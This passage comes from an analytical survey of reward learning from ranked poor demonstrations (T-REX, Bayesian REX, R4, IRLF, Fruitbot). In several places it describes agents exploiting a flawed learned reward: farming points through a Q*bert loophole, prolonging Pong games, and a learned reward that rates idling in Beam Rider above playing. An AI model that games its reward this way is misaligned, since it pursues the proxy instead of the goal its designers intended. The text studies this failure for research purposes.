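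It is unclear why the learned reward led the agent there. The network gave its highest reward to a screen from the second level, so it seems to have learned that later levels are better. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the agent's behavior with Coily. The agent may have mainly learned to stay alive. Before training it, the researchers converted every reward to a number between 0 and 1, so each extra frame added to the total. Getting rid of Coily removes a threat, and the points could be a side effect.

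Other results also suggest that a high score in Q\*bert is weak evidence of a good reward. T-REX scored even higher, 66,082, when it used less accurate rankings from crowd workers. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, agents rewarded only for exploring averaged 54,169, against the demonstrator's 6,246. The standard deviation over ten runs was 68,305, larger than the average. Agents in some runs may have found a very high-scoring routine that the others didn't.

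Whether the agent succeeds also depends on the intended goal. The trick earns real points, so the agent plays very well by score alone. But if the goal was to finish the pyramid, the score is itself a faulty reward, much as it was in CoastRunners.

### Pong: better than the recordings, but not trying to win

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and the first to 21 points wins. A player's score is their points minus their opponent's. The best recording had a score of −6 and the T-REX agent averaged −2, so the experiment counts as a success. But Brown and colleagues concluded from the extrapolation plot and the agent's play that the reward had overfitted to the recordings. It favoured long games that neither side won by much.

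Pong's scoring is a likely explanation. A 21–0 loss takes 21 points to play, while a 21–15 loss takes 36. All twelve recordings were losses, so the better ones contained more points and probably lasted longer. Among wins, better games contain fewer points, since a 21–15 win also takes 36 points but a 21–0 win takes only 21. A reward for keeping the game going would therefore rank all twelve recordings correctly but still rank an overwhelming win below a narrow loss.

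The training snippets were all the same length, so they didn't show how long a game lasted. The network could still have learned to reward frames that showed a steady rally, with the ball in play and the paddle in position. Converting the rewards to positive numbers would then have further strengthened the incentive to prolong games.

A wider range of recordings might have fixed this. If even two or three had been clear wins, short games would have ranked at the top, and a reward for long rallies would no longer have fit the ranking.

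### Why a high score is weak evidence

Training an agent tests a reward only on the behaviour the agent tries. The reward may be badly wrong about other behaviour, which another agent, or the same one after longer training, might discover.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* reports that in Beam Rider, a space shooting game, an agent trained on the average learned reward scored 5,505 points, about four times as many as the best recorded demonstration. The researchers also compared the predicted returns of several fixed policies, including one that never does anything. The idle policy scored no points, but its game continued until the software stopped it after 99,994 steps.

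| Policy | True score | Steps per game | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained agent | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 |

The predicted reward per step was about 19 times as high for real play as for doing nothing. But the idle game lasted about 34 times as long, so its total predicted reward was higher. An agent that maximised the plain total would therefore get more predicted reward by not playing.

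The trained agent may have avoided this because of discounting. If rewards thousands of steps away count for almost nothing, the agent favors the behavior with the higher reward per step. In that case, the good score depended partly on a setting of the learning algorithm, and the reward was still wrong about idling.

An extrapolation plot could also miss this problem. Beam Rider was one of the five games where T-REX's predictions rose with the true score, but a plot made from ordinary play contains no games in which the player idles. The plots are more informative than a single agent's score because they cover play at many skill levels. To reveal errors like this one, they would also need to include strange behaviour that is absent from sensible play. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents can discover such behaviour on their own when the reward stays fixed.

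### Was T-REX really cheaper?

Brown and colleagues argued that their method needs far less human input than the one by Ibarz and colleagues, which combines demonstrations with comparisons made during training. They cited 66 comparisons for their method and 3,400 for the other, but the scores they quoted for the other method match runs that used 6,800, so the nominal gap is even wider.

| Game | Best recording given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to Ibarz and colleagues' agent | That agent's score |
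|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 79 | 85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 | 500 |

T-REX scored higher in three of these seven games and lower in four. That is impressive given how few comparisons it used, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the ranking alone.

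The two studies differed most in their demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues used an expert game tester, whose demonstrations were on average 38 times better than the T-REX recordings. Their agent beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, but those demonstrations were much harder to beat. In Seaquest, the best one scored 101,120 points, compared with 600 for T-REX. The expert play also gave their agent a large advantage in Hero, which is difficult to explore without help.

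Ibarz and colleagues also used a different set of games, which included Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, both very hard to explore, and left out Space Invaders. They hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, and in Seaquest it never learned to surface for air, which kept its scores low. This may partly explain T-REX's narrow win in that game.

The learning algorithms also differed, which can affect scores as much as the labels do. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations, and it scored about 3,000 in Beam Rider and 100 in Breakout. Christiano and colleagues had earlier trained an agent with another algorithm and 5,500 comparisons, and it scored about 10,000 in Beam Rider and 20 in Breakout.

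In both cases a program used the game score to make the comparisons, so neither set of scores measures human time. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person can label 750 pairs of short clips an hour, so 6,800 would take about nine hours. Ranking twelve games should take much less time, but someone also has to obtain twelve recordings of suitably varied quality. The recordings in the T-REX experiment came from an agent trained on the game score, which the method is supposed to do without.

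### Results since 2019

There seem to be no Atari scores from 2025 or 2026 for agents trained on ranked recordings of poor play, so the 2019 experiment remains the main evidence. More recent research has mostly changed either the training or the kind of recordings. Sestini and colleagues, for example, developed an offline version of the training, while *Imitating the Imperfect* uses recordings without a ranking and infers how skilled each demonstrator was.

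*Rank-Then-Act* (2026) ranks the frames within a recording. It trains a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to put the shuffled frames of an expert's video back in order. An agent then receives more reward the more consistently the model's estimate of the agent's progress rises over time. In the puzzle game Catrap and other games, the rank correlation between the model's order and the true order soon exceeded 0.9 for almost all videos. But the method needs expert videos, in which later frames usually show more progress, because a bad player may just get more and more stuck as the recording goes on.

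Rankings may not be necessary just to get high Atari scores. The full method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* scored 11,453 in Beam Rider, more than three times T-REX's result. It was given only a tenth of one life of play from a demonstrator who averaged 1,918. Its advantage over other imitation methods was smaller on simulated robots, perhaps because novelty and reward are less closely related there.

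## What does a graded ranking add to labels of good and bad?

Ranking twelve recordings takes more effort than sorting them into good and bad. In return, each step up the ranking limits how much one thing in the game can be worth compared with another. Take four Enduro drivers:

| Driver | Cars overtaken | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 (best) | 18 | 11 |

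Suppose an overtake adds 1 point and a crash subtracts c points, with c unknown. Driver 2 ranks above driver 1 with five more overtakes and two more crashes, so c must be below 2.5. Driver 3 ranks above driver 2 with two fewer overtakes and two fewer crashes, so c must be above 1. Driver 4 ranks above driver 3 with ten more overtakes and five more crashes, so c must be below 2. The ranking therefore puts c between 1 and 2.

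If someone only sorts drivers 3 and 4 into good and drivers 1 and 2 into bad, c can be anywhere between 1 and 2.6. If they only pick driver 4 as the best, c must be below 2 but could be zero, so the learner can't infer that crashes are bad. The value of c can change how an agent drives. An agent would avoid a manoeuvre that gains nine overtakes but causes four crashes if c were 2.5, whereas the same manoeuvre would be worth 3 points if c were 1.5.

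With more features, each comparison has the same form. If recording B ranks above recording A, then

w₁(B₁ − A₁) + w₂(B₂ − A₂) + … > 0

where w₁ is the value of the first feature, and A₁ and B₁ are its totals in the two recordings. Adding the inequality for drivers 1 and 2 to the one for drivers 2 and 3 gives the one for drivers 1 and 3. So a ranking of twelve recordings contains at most 11 separate constraints, and the other 55 of its 66 comparisons follow from them. The count of 66 overstates how much the ranker has told T-REX.

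### What optimal play leaves undecided

Even a perfect demonstration doesn't show how the actions the expert avoided compare with each other. In their D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues gave an example with three actions, one of which is best and another far worse than the remaining one. In a game, these could be opening doors to treasure, an empty room and a pit of spikes. An expert always chooses the treasure, so a reward of 1 for the treasure and 0 for the other two rooms explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. An agent trained on this reward plays well until the treasure door is locked, and then has no reason to prefer the empty room to the pit. Ranking one recording of each door would have shown that the empty room is better.

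They also proved that knowing a full ranking of all policies never leaves a wider range of possible rewards than knowing only the optimal policy. This follows because knowing that a policy is optimal means knowing that it does at least as well as every other policy, and a full ranking includes all those comparisons plus the comparisons among the other policies.

"Never wider" still allows the two ranges to be equal. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that with unlimited data, comparisons leave a strictly smaller range than demonstrations. They assume there is at least one pair of suboptimal trajectories whose order can't be inferred from the demonstrations, as with the empty room and the pit.

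Neither proof shows that ranked bad play is better than an expert demonstration, because both assume a complete and error-free ranking that includes optimal play. Twelve poor recordings make up only a tiny part of such a ranking. With little data, demonstrations can be more informative than comparisons. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five queries of each kind in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most. An optimal demonstration implies that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative at every step, while a comparison supplies a single inequality. Comparisons narrowed the range about as far after 15 to 20 queries.

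### How fast the possibilities shrink

Brown and colleagues estimated how many comparisons it takes to rule out x percent of the wrong rewards. If each random comparison eliminates half of those that remain, the number is

k = log₂[1 / (1 − x/100)]

Four comparisons would then eliminate more than 90 percent of the wrong rewards, and seven would eliminate more than 99 percent. A ranking of 12 recordings contains 11 separate constraints, which would leave one in every 2,048 wrong rewards.

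The halving rule is too optimistic, because the wrong rewards that remain are increasingly similar to the right one. A reward that is almost right orders nearly every pair correctly, so a random comparison rarely eliminates it. With just two features, the average share of rewards that remains after k random comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so 11 comparisons leave an average of one twelfth. The halving rule is much more accurate for the first few comparisons when there are many features.

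Real recordings aren't random samples either. Successive stages of one agent's training may differ mostly in the same way, for example by containing more and more overtakes, so each step repeats much of what the previous one showed. Among the four drivers, only the step from driver 2 to driver 3 showed that crashes carry any penalty, while the other two steps just put an upper limit on its size.

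### When is the reward good enough to beat the demonstrators?

A smaller range of possible rewards is useful only if the agent ends up playing better. Brown and colleagues proved that the agent is guaranteed to beat the demonstrators' average return if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε_max / (1 − γ)

J(best) is the highest return any policy can achieve, and J(demonstrations) is the average return of the recordings, both under the true reward. γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation. ε_Φ is the largest difference, for any one feature, between the optimal policy's discounted total over a game and the trained agent's. The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be the outputs of a neural network's second-to-last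 layer, so the theorem covers networks like T-REX's if their last layer is suitably scaled.

The right-hand side limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible play. If the demonstrators fall short by more than that, the agent must outperform them. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the best policy earns 1 point per frame, for a discounted return of 100. If the demonstrators average 80 and the agent matches the optimal policy's feature totals, the guarantee holds if the learned reward is always off by less than 0.1. If the demonstrators average 20, the error can be anything below 0.4.

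Bad demonstrators are easier to beat, so it is less impressive when an agent outscores recordings that reached only a small part of the possible score. The theorem's condition is hard to check in practice because it depends on the true reward and because ε_max covers every possible screen, including those that appear in none of the recordings. An agent may also beat its demonstrators without meeting the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. Rankings don't appear in the theorem. They are used to make the learned reward more accurate, but the proof doesn't guarantee that twelve recordings make it accurate enough.

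### Demonstrators who are bad by a known amount

A ranking isn't the only way to learn from bad players without treating them as experts. Kim and colleagues instead assumed a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. A reward remains possible if, for every demonstrator k,

best return under the reward − return of demonstrator k under the reward ≤ εₖ

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink or stay the same. It provably shrinks if εₖ is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on combinations of situation and action that no earlier one tried, divided by the number of combinations already tried. If earlier demonstrators tried 100 combinations and the new one spends half its time on others, εₖ has to be below 0.005. This condition is strict, partly because the rewards are scaled to add up to 1 over all combinations.

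They also proved that none of the demonstrators needs to be nearly optimal. Roughly, it is enough that every seriously wrong reward breaks the limit for at least one of them. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward, with 0 as the ideal. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that treats demonstrators as noisy experts, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

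Ranking would be awkward here because the demonstrators know different portals and no demonstrator is clearly better overall. Kim and colleagues left a ranking method out of the published comparison for this reason and because it did worse than the other two methods.

But a constant reward satisfies every limit in their approach, a problem that ranking solves. To choose a useful reward, they maximised the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a policy known to be much worse. This comparison is in effect a ranking with two levels. The limits must also be supplied. A person can often say which of two games was better, but would find it harder to say that a player fell at most 10 percent short of the best possible play.

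### Ranked random play in 100 small worlds

The most direct test of graded rankings is in the appendix to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. The researchers generated 100 random 6-by-6 grid worlds, scattered four features over the squares, and gave each feature a hidden value. They recorded 20-step runs of entirely random movement and ranked the recordings by true return.

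The researchers compared Bayesian REX, which learns from a ranking, with ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator nearly always picks the best action. Both methods sample many possible reward functions and average them. The researchers found the best policy for the average reward and measured its loss, which is how much less true return it earned than the optimal policy. Returns in these worlds lie between −10 and 10, so a loss of 3 is large.

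| Recordings and method | 2 recordings | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play, ordinary method | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Random play, ranked | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Optimal play, ordinary method | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Optimal play, ranked above random play | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The ordinary method didn't improve with more random play, because it treated that play as purposeful. With a ranking, 20 random recordings were about as useful as 20 optimal ones. Two ranked random recordings were far less useful than two optimal ones, as one would expect, since they give only one inequality for four unknown values.

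The researchers also tested good and bad labels by labelling some recordings from the top of the 20 ranked ones as good and the same number from the bottom as bad. They gave these to a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning designed for such labels. The loss was 1.120 with one recording of each kind, 0.843 with two, 1.124 with five and 2.111 with ten. It was highest with all 20 recordings, probably because half of them counted as good even though many were mediocre.

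A graded ranking seems to help, but most of the difference between a loss of 0.843 with good and bad labels and 0.006 with a full ranking may come from the choice of method. The two methods interpret a recording differently, and the one for good and bad labels builds on a method that expects good play to be close to optimal. The last row of the table is arguably a fairer comparison, because it uses the ranking method with only two levels, optimal play above random play. The loss there levels off at 0.034, more than five times the loss from a full ranking of random play, even though the better recordings were perfect. A cleaner test would give the ranking method the same 20 recordings twice, once in full order and once split into a better and a worse half.

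These worlds are also much easier than Atari. The learner was given the four features in advance, and the rankings contained no errors. Random movement visited enough of the grid to show what each feature was worth, whereas random play in Enduro almost never passes a car.

### How far apart are two recordings?

A ranking still leaves out how much better one recording is than another. Kim and colleagues showed how this information could help. If adjacent recordings in a ranking of twelve differ by at least 0.05, the 11 steps between the best and worst add up to at least 0.55, which rules out rewards that barely distinguish the two.

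Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, estimated such distances without asking anyone. As in D-REX, their recordings came from a cloned policy with different amounts of random action mixed in. They assumed that the difference in return between two recordings is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them:

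|R(A) − R(B)| ∝ distance between policy A and policy B

For policies of this kind, the distance is the difference in noise level multiplied by (1 − 1/number of actions). With 18 actions, a policy that acts randomly 25 percent of the time is about 0.24 away from one that acts randomly 50 percent of the time.

They didn't train the network to predict differences in return directly, because they had no good way to choose the constant of proportionality. Instead, they used the distances to shape the network's internal description of each snippet, a list of numbers from which it computes the rewards. The loss has two parts:

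L = L_distance + λ × L_ranking

L_distance = − Σ (1 − dₙ) ln { exp(X·Xₙ/ρ) / Σ exp(X·Xₗ/ρ) }

L_ranking is the T-REX loss, and λ, usually 0.1, sets its weight. X describes one snippet, Xₙ describes another, and dₙ is the distance between their policies. X·Xₙ is large when the two descriptions are similar, and the constant ρ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over all the snippets in the comparison. Minimising L_distance pulls together the descriptions of snippets from similar policies and pushes the others apart.

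Their network was also a transformer, which reads 20 consecutive frames and actions together instead of scoring each frame separately. In their six Atari games, this change was often as important as the distances:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Transformer without distances | Transformer with distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,092 | 4,675 | 5,321 | 6,157 |
| Breakout | 230 | 234 | 261 | 262 |
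| Pong | 20 | 1.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 21,934 | 45,284 | 125,903 |
| Seaquest | 780 | 773 | 818 | 995 |
| Space Invaders | 880 | 806 | 1,388 | 1,641 |

The full method beat D-REX in all six games, but the distances explain only part of the improvement. They made no difference in Breakout and slightly lowered the score in Pong. The large gain in Q\*bert comes from a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. In Space Invaders, the distances added 253 points, well within the reported spread of 664. The distances helped most clearly in Seaquest and on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, where the return rose from 1,898 to 4,960.

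The assumption behind the distances is questionable. Li and colleagues supported it by proving that the difference in return can't exceed 2r_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest distance between the policies in any situation, where r_max is the largest possible reward. This is only an upper limit, so policies that are far apart could still earn the same return. It is also very loose. When γ is 0.99, two policies can never differ in return by more than 200 r_max, so the limit is uninformative once the distance passes 0.01. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* had already modelled the relationship between noise and performance as an S-shaped curve, in which equal steps in noise don't produce equal steps in return.

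The method also can't measure how far apart ordinary recordings of people playing are in quality, because nobody knows the recordings' noise levels. Someone would have to judge the gaps.

### Bad, neutral and good as places in an order

Ratings are a simpler way to collect graded judgements. A person labels each recording bad, neutral or good without comparing it with the others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that learns from such ratings.

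R4 numbers the ratings from 0 upwards and draws one recording from each class. The reward network predicts their returns, and the program ranks those returns, again starting from 0. The loss is the average squared difference between each recording's predicted rank and its rating:

L = (1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose the three recordings have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the network's returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 2/3. Ordinary ranks would make training difficult because a slight change in a return usually leaves its rank unchanged, which gives the network no direction to improve in. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as the returns change. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, but might have soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

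An earlier rating-based method assigned each rating a fixed range of returns, and its loss pulled all the recordings with that rating towards the middle of the range. If two Enduro drivers overtake 60 and 95 cars and both count as good, that loss pushes their returns towards the same value, while R4's loss allows them to differ. Kharyal and colleagues proved that the true reward always minimises R4's loss but doesn't always minimise the earlier one. They also proved that the rewards that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated recording a higher return than every lower-rated one. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the network can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks reproduce the true order.

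This guarantee also shows that R4 uses only the order of the ratings, so calling a recording "bad" only places it below the neutral ones. R4 also uses less information than a full ranking. If a person rates twelve recordings and puts four in each of the three classes, the ratings order 48 of the 66 pairs, compared with 36 for an even split into good and bad. In return, the rater needs to make only twelve separate judgements and never has to choose between two recordings that seem equally good.

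R4 matched or outperformed earlier methods based on ratings and preferences on simulated robots, with ratings generated by a program. It also beat the earlier rating-based method when people provided the ratings on two robot tasks, although results varied considerably between participants. Kharyal and colleagues didn't test it on Atari. Early in training, when nearly every attempt is poor, they divide the poor attempts into several classes, then merge these once better attempts appear. This design would suit recordings of bad play.

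### What the recordings can't show

No grading method can add information that the recordings lack. If a feature has the same total in two recordings, it cancels out of the inequality that compares them, so the comparison puts no limit on the feature's value. Larian and colleagues proved more generally that if some combination of features never differs between the trajectories possible in one environment, even unlimited feedback there can't determine its value, and the error may show up only in another environment.

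Even when a feature can vary in the game, it may still not vary in recordings of bad play. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. If enemies sink the submarine within the first few seconds of every recording, no player needs to surface, and the ranking can't show that surfacing matters. An agent that learns to avoid the enemies will then run out of air.

A feature can also stop mattering above the demonstrators' level. Suppose that weak players in a shooting game often run out of ammunition, so those who collect more of it rank higher. A strong player needs only 20 rounds and gains nothing from more. The ranking doesn't show that limit, so an agent trained on the learned reward may spend its time collecting ammunition it doesn't need. In Pong, long games were a sign of better play until players started to win, and then became a sign of worse play.

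More comparisons of similar recordings don't help with this. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen comparisons taught less than emergency stops, where a person halts the agent just before it does something harmful. The stops mostly happened next to the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. When they chose informative layouts and queries, the learned rewards worked almost perfectly on held-out layouts. Their teacher already knew the true reward, but a game designer could apply the idea by recording play on levels that test different skills. That would help with hazards that weak players encounter on only some levels, but not with the air supply in Seaquest unless at least one recorded player survived long enough to need it.

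## Does ranking bad play lowest teach an agent to avoid it?

Ranking bad play lowest teaches an agent to avoid a particular mistake only if the ranking also includes similar play without that mistake. Otherwise the reward network can often fit the ranking using another difference, such as the points the bad player failed to earn. The few experiments on this are small, and their results are mixed.

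### A penalty without a zero

In a game's own score, a penalty is a negative number. In a reward learned from equal-length snippets, the sign of a number means nothing. To see why, add a constant c to the predicted reward for every frame. If each snippet has n frames, the new returns are

R′(A) = R(A) + nc

R′(B) = R(B) + nc

Both returns change by the same amount, so the Bradley-Terry probability and the loss stay the same for every value of c.

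Suppose a player should collect fruit and avoid eggs, and the network predicts a reward of 0 for an empty frame, 1 for collecting a fruit and −2 for touching an egg. Adding 3 to each gives 3, 4 and 1, which fits any ranking of equal-length snippets equally well. The rankings therefore determine only that bad play scores lower than the alternatives, not whether its reward is negative. With the new values, touching an egg earns a positive reward, but the agent still does worse than if it had an empty frame, which earns 3.

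If every game lasts equally long, the constant doesn't affect the agent either, since it raises every policy's return by the same amount. But if the agent's behaviour affects how long the game lasts, the constant can change which behaviour is best. With rewards of 3, 4 and 1, the agent gains by prolonging the game, even if it touches an egg in every extra frame. Subtracting 3 from the original rewards instead gives −3, −2 and −5, so the agent does best by ending the game as soon as possible. Equal-length snippets can show that touching an egg is worse than missing it, but not whether touching it is worse than the game ending.

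T-REX's conversion of rewards to numbers between 0 and 1 rules out negative rewards. But the formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) for a prediction r, lets the arbitrary constant affect the agent in another way:

| Frame | Prediction | After conversion | Prediction plus 3 | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fruit | 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Egg | −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |

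Suppose the agent can reach two extra fruit by touching one egg. With the original predictions, it gains 0.46 from the fruit and loses 0.38 from the egg, so it should touch the egg. With the shifted predictions, it gains 0.06 and loses 0.22, so it should avoid the egg. The ranking gives no reason to prefer one set of predictions to the other.

### Was it the eggs or the fruit?

Even the claim that eggs are worse than empty space needs the right comparison. Consider three recordings from the same game:

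| Recording | Fruit | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

Let f be the value of a fruit and e the value of an egg, both measured relative to an empty frame. If the ranker places A above C, then

4f > f + 2e, or 3f > 2e

A reward of 1 for fruit and 0 for eggs satisfies this, and so does a reward of 1 for each. Player C collected less fruit than player A, and that alone can explain the lower rank. If the ranker places B above C, then

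f > f + 2e, or e < 0

The fruit cancels, so only the eggs can explain the difference. Cancellation helps here, although it was a problem in the last section, where it hid a feature that two recordings had in common.

The inequalities show what a comparison requires, but training can go further. Starting from zero, a network trained on A and C would raise the value of fruit and lower the value of eggs, because the comparison doesn't identify which of the two mattered. The downward push on eggs weakens once other comparisons have raised the value of fruit. If f is already 1 and e is still 0, the predicted return of A exceeds that of C by 3. The network then gives the correct order a probability of 0.95, so each egg frame gets a downward push of only 0.05. B and C still have equal predicted returns, so the same egg frames get a push of 0.5 from that pair, about ten times as much.

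A bad recording is most informative when the ranker can compare it with similar play without the mistake. Random play is therefore a poor negative demonstration. A player who moves at random touches eggs but also misses most of the fruit, so a network that has learned the value of fruit will rank that player low without learning anything about eggs.

### Fruitbot and the penalties that T-REX missed

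*Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, by Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, describes a 2020 project in which a small team ran into this problem in a real game. The project was part of the AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers. The account is informal and unfinished, with notes in place of several plots, so it contains few numbers. No finished version seems to have followed, and the project's code repository, lzil's *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, reports no results.

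To test whether T-REX still works when the levels keep changing, the team chose four of the Procgen games by Cobbe and colleagues. In Coinrun the player dodges enemies to reach a coin, in Starpilot the player shoots enemies in a scrolling landscape, and in Bigfish a small fish grows by eating others. In Fruitbot, the only one of the four that subtracts points, the player eats fruit and avoids other items, such as eggs and ice cream.

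For each game, the researchers trained agents on the true score with PPO and saved copies throughout training. They then recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level and played by a randomly chosen copy. They kept 500 demonstrations for testing and drew training sets of 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 from the other 1,500. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

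The researchers expected more demonstrations to give better rewards. The networks often identified which of two snippets came from the better recording, but the correlation between predicted and true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative. In a few exploratory runs, agents trained on the learned rewards played very badly.

The arbitrary constant may explain how a network could order snippets fairly well and still produce a strongly negative correlation, if the team measured the correlation over whole recordings of different lengths. Suppose one game lasts 100 frames and contains 2 fruit, and another lasts 300 frames and contains 8. With a reward of 1 per fruit and 0 otherwise, the returns are 2 and 8. Subtracting 0.1 from every frame leaves the loss on equal-length snippets unchanged, but the returns become −8 and −22, so the better game now has the lower return. Makiievskyi and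 colleagues found that taking the absolute value of each prediction removed the very negative correlations, which fits this explanation because longer games then get higher totals. They stopped taking absolute values because they saw little justification for it.

The researchers found another problem when they plotted the predicted rewards over the course of a level. The network gave negative rewards to early frames and increasingly high rewards to later ones, so the running total formed a U shape. It seemed to have learned mainly that later frames are better, which T-REX's rule for choosing snippets can encourage. The researchers weren't sure how the network could tell early frames from late ones on levels it had never seen, but they suspected it used the backgrounds, because Procgen has a fixed number of them.

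To test whether wrong labels were to blame, the researchers labelled each pair of snippets by the points earned in those snippets, instead of by the rank of the whole recordings. The network would not normally have this information. The learned rewards became much better in various games, but in Fruitbot the network still missed the penalties. Its running total rose when the player ate fruit, as it should, but didn't fall when the player picked up something else.

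The team's explanation was that trained agents mostly avoid the bad items, so the recordings contain few collisions and many successful escapes, which leave the score unchanged. The network would then learn that fruit is good and everything else is neutral. This explanation did not satisfy them, because they had deliberately included poor recordings, a fair number of which lost points. Adding more low-quality demonstrations did not help in preliminary experiments.

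Their explanation may be better than they thought. Suppose that 2 percent of snippets contain an egg. Then only about 4 percent of random pairs, or about 235 out of 6,000, have an egg in exactly one snippet. In many of those, the snippet with the egg also contains less fruit, so the network can rank the pair correctly from the fruit alone. Adding bad players raises the number of eggs, but if they also miss fruit, most of the added pairs can also be ranked by fruit alone. Since every demonstration came from a different level, no two recordings differed only in their eggs.

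The plots may also have been too strict a test. The researchers looked for negative predictions, but the position of zero is arbitrary. If the network predicts 3 for an empty frame and 1 for an egg, it has learned a penalty, yet the running total keeps rising and only flattens slightly at the egg. A fairer test would compare the prediction for each egg frame with the prediction for a nearly identical frame without the egg. The write-up doesn't include that comparison, so the network may have learned a penalty too small to see in the plots, though a large one would probably have clearly flattened the curve.

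By the end, the team doubted that T-REX was worth pursuing. They saw little sign in the original experiments that agents had learned more than how to survive longer, which usually raises the score in Atari but wouldn't be enough in Fruitbot. The results in Pong and Q\*bert somewhat support this view, but those in Breakout and Space Invaders count against it. The team also mention a possible bug and had no successful Atari run to check their code against, which are further reasons for caution.

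### Learning from failures

Instead of ranking bad examples, other researchers had given the learner a set of successes and a set of failures. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), pointed out that a failure is harder to interpret than a success. A learner can try to imitate even an imperfect success, but a failure might be entirely wrong or wrong in only one detail.

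Their method, IRLF, extends maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy whose feature totals match those of the successful demonstrations while otherwise leaving its actions as random as possible. The reward for each feature is the sum of two weights, one learned from successes and one from failures:

reward weight = w(success) + w(failure)

w(failure) = (learner's total − total in the failures) / λ

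The learner's total is how much of the feature its current policy collects from the same starting points as the failures, and λ controls how strongly the failures count. Suppose the failed recordings contain 3 collisions on average and the learner's policy causes 0.5. With λ equal to 1, collisions get a failure weight of −2.5. Once the learner stops colliding altogether, the weight becomes −3, so the penalty remains after the learner has learned to avoid collisions. If the failed recordings reach the target as often as the learner does, that feature gets a failure weight of 0, and the learner can keep imitating the successes.

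When recordings are only partly bad, IRLF penalises what appears more in the failures than in the learner's own play, and leaves alone what the two share. λ starts large and shrinks during training. Osa and colleagues write that the method first finds good weights for the successes and then uses the failures.

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. They varied the relationship between the two kinds of demonstration:

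| Scenario | Successful demonstrator | Failed demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reaches the target, avoids the obstacle | Seeks the obstacle |
| Overlapping | Reaches the target, avoids the obstacle | Seeks both the obstacle and the target |
| Complementary | Reaches the target, ignores the obstacle | Seeks the obstacle |

In all three scenarios, IRLF earned more of the intended reward than the ordinary method over 20 runs. In the contrasting scenario, it kept its advantage even when the successful demonstrations covered 2,000 starting positions and the failures only five. A plot of the learned rewards shows that IRLF's reward was low around the obstacle while the ordinary method's was flat, which may explain its advantage. Successful players keep away from an obstacle, so their recordings contain little evidence of how bad it would be to hit it.

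The complementary scenario is the clearest case of bad play teaching avoidance. The successful demonstrator didn't care about the obstacle, so only the failed demonstrations contained evidence that hitting it was bad. The robot ended up avoiding the obstacle better than the successful demonstrator did.

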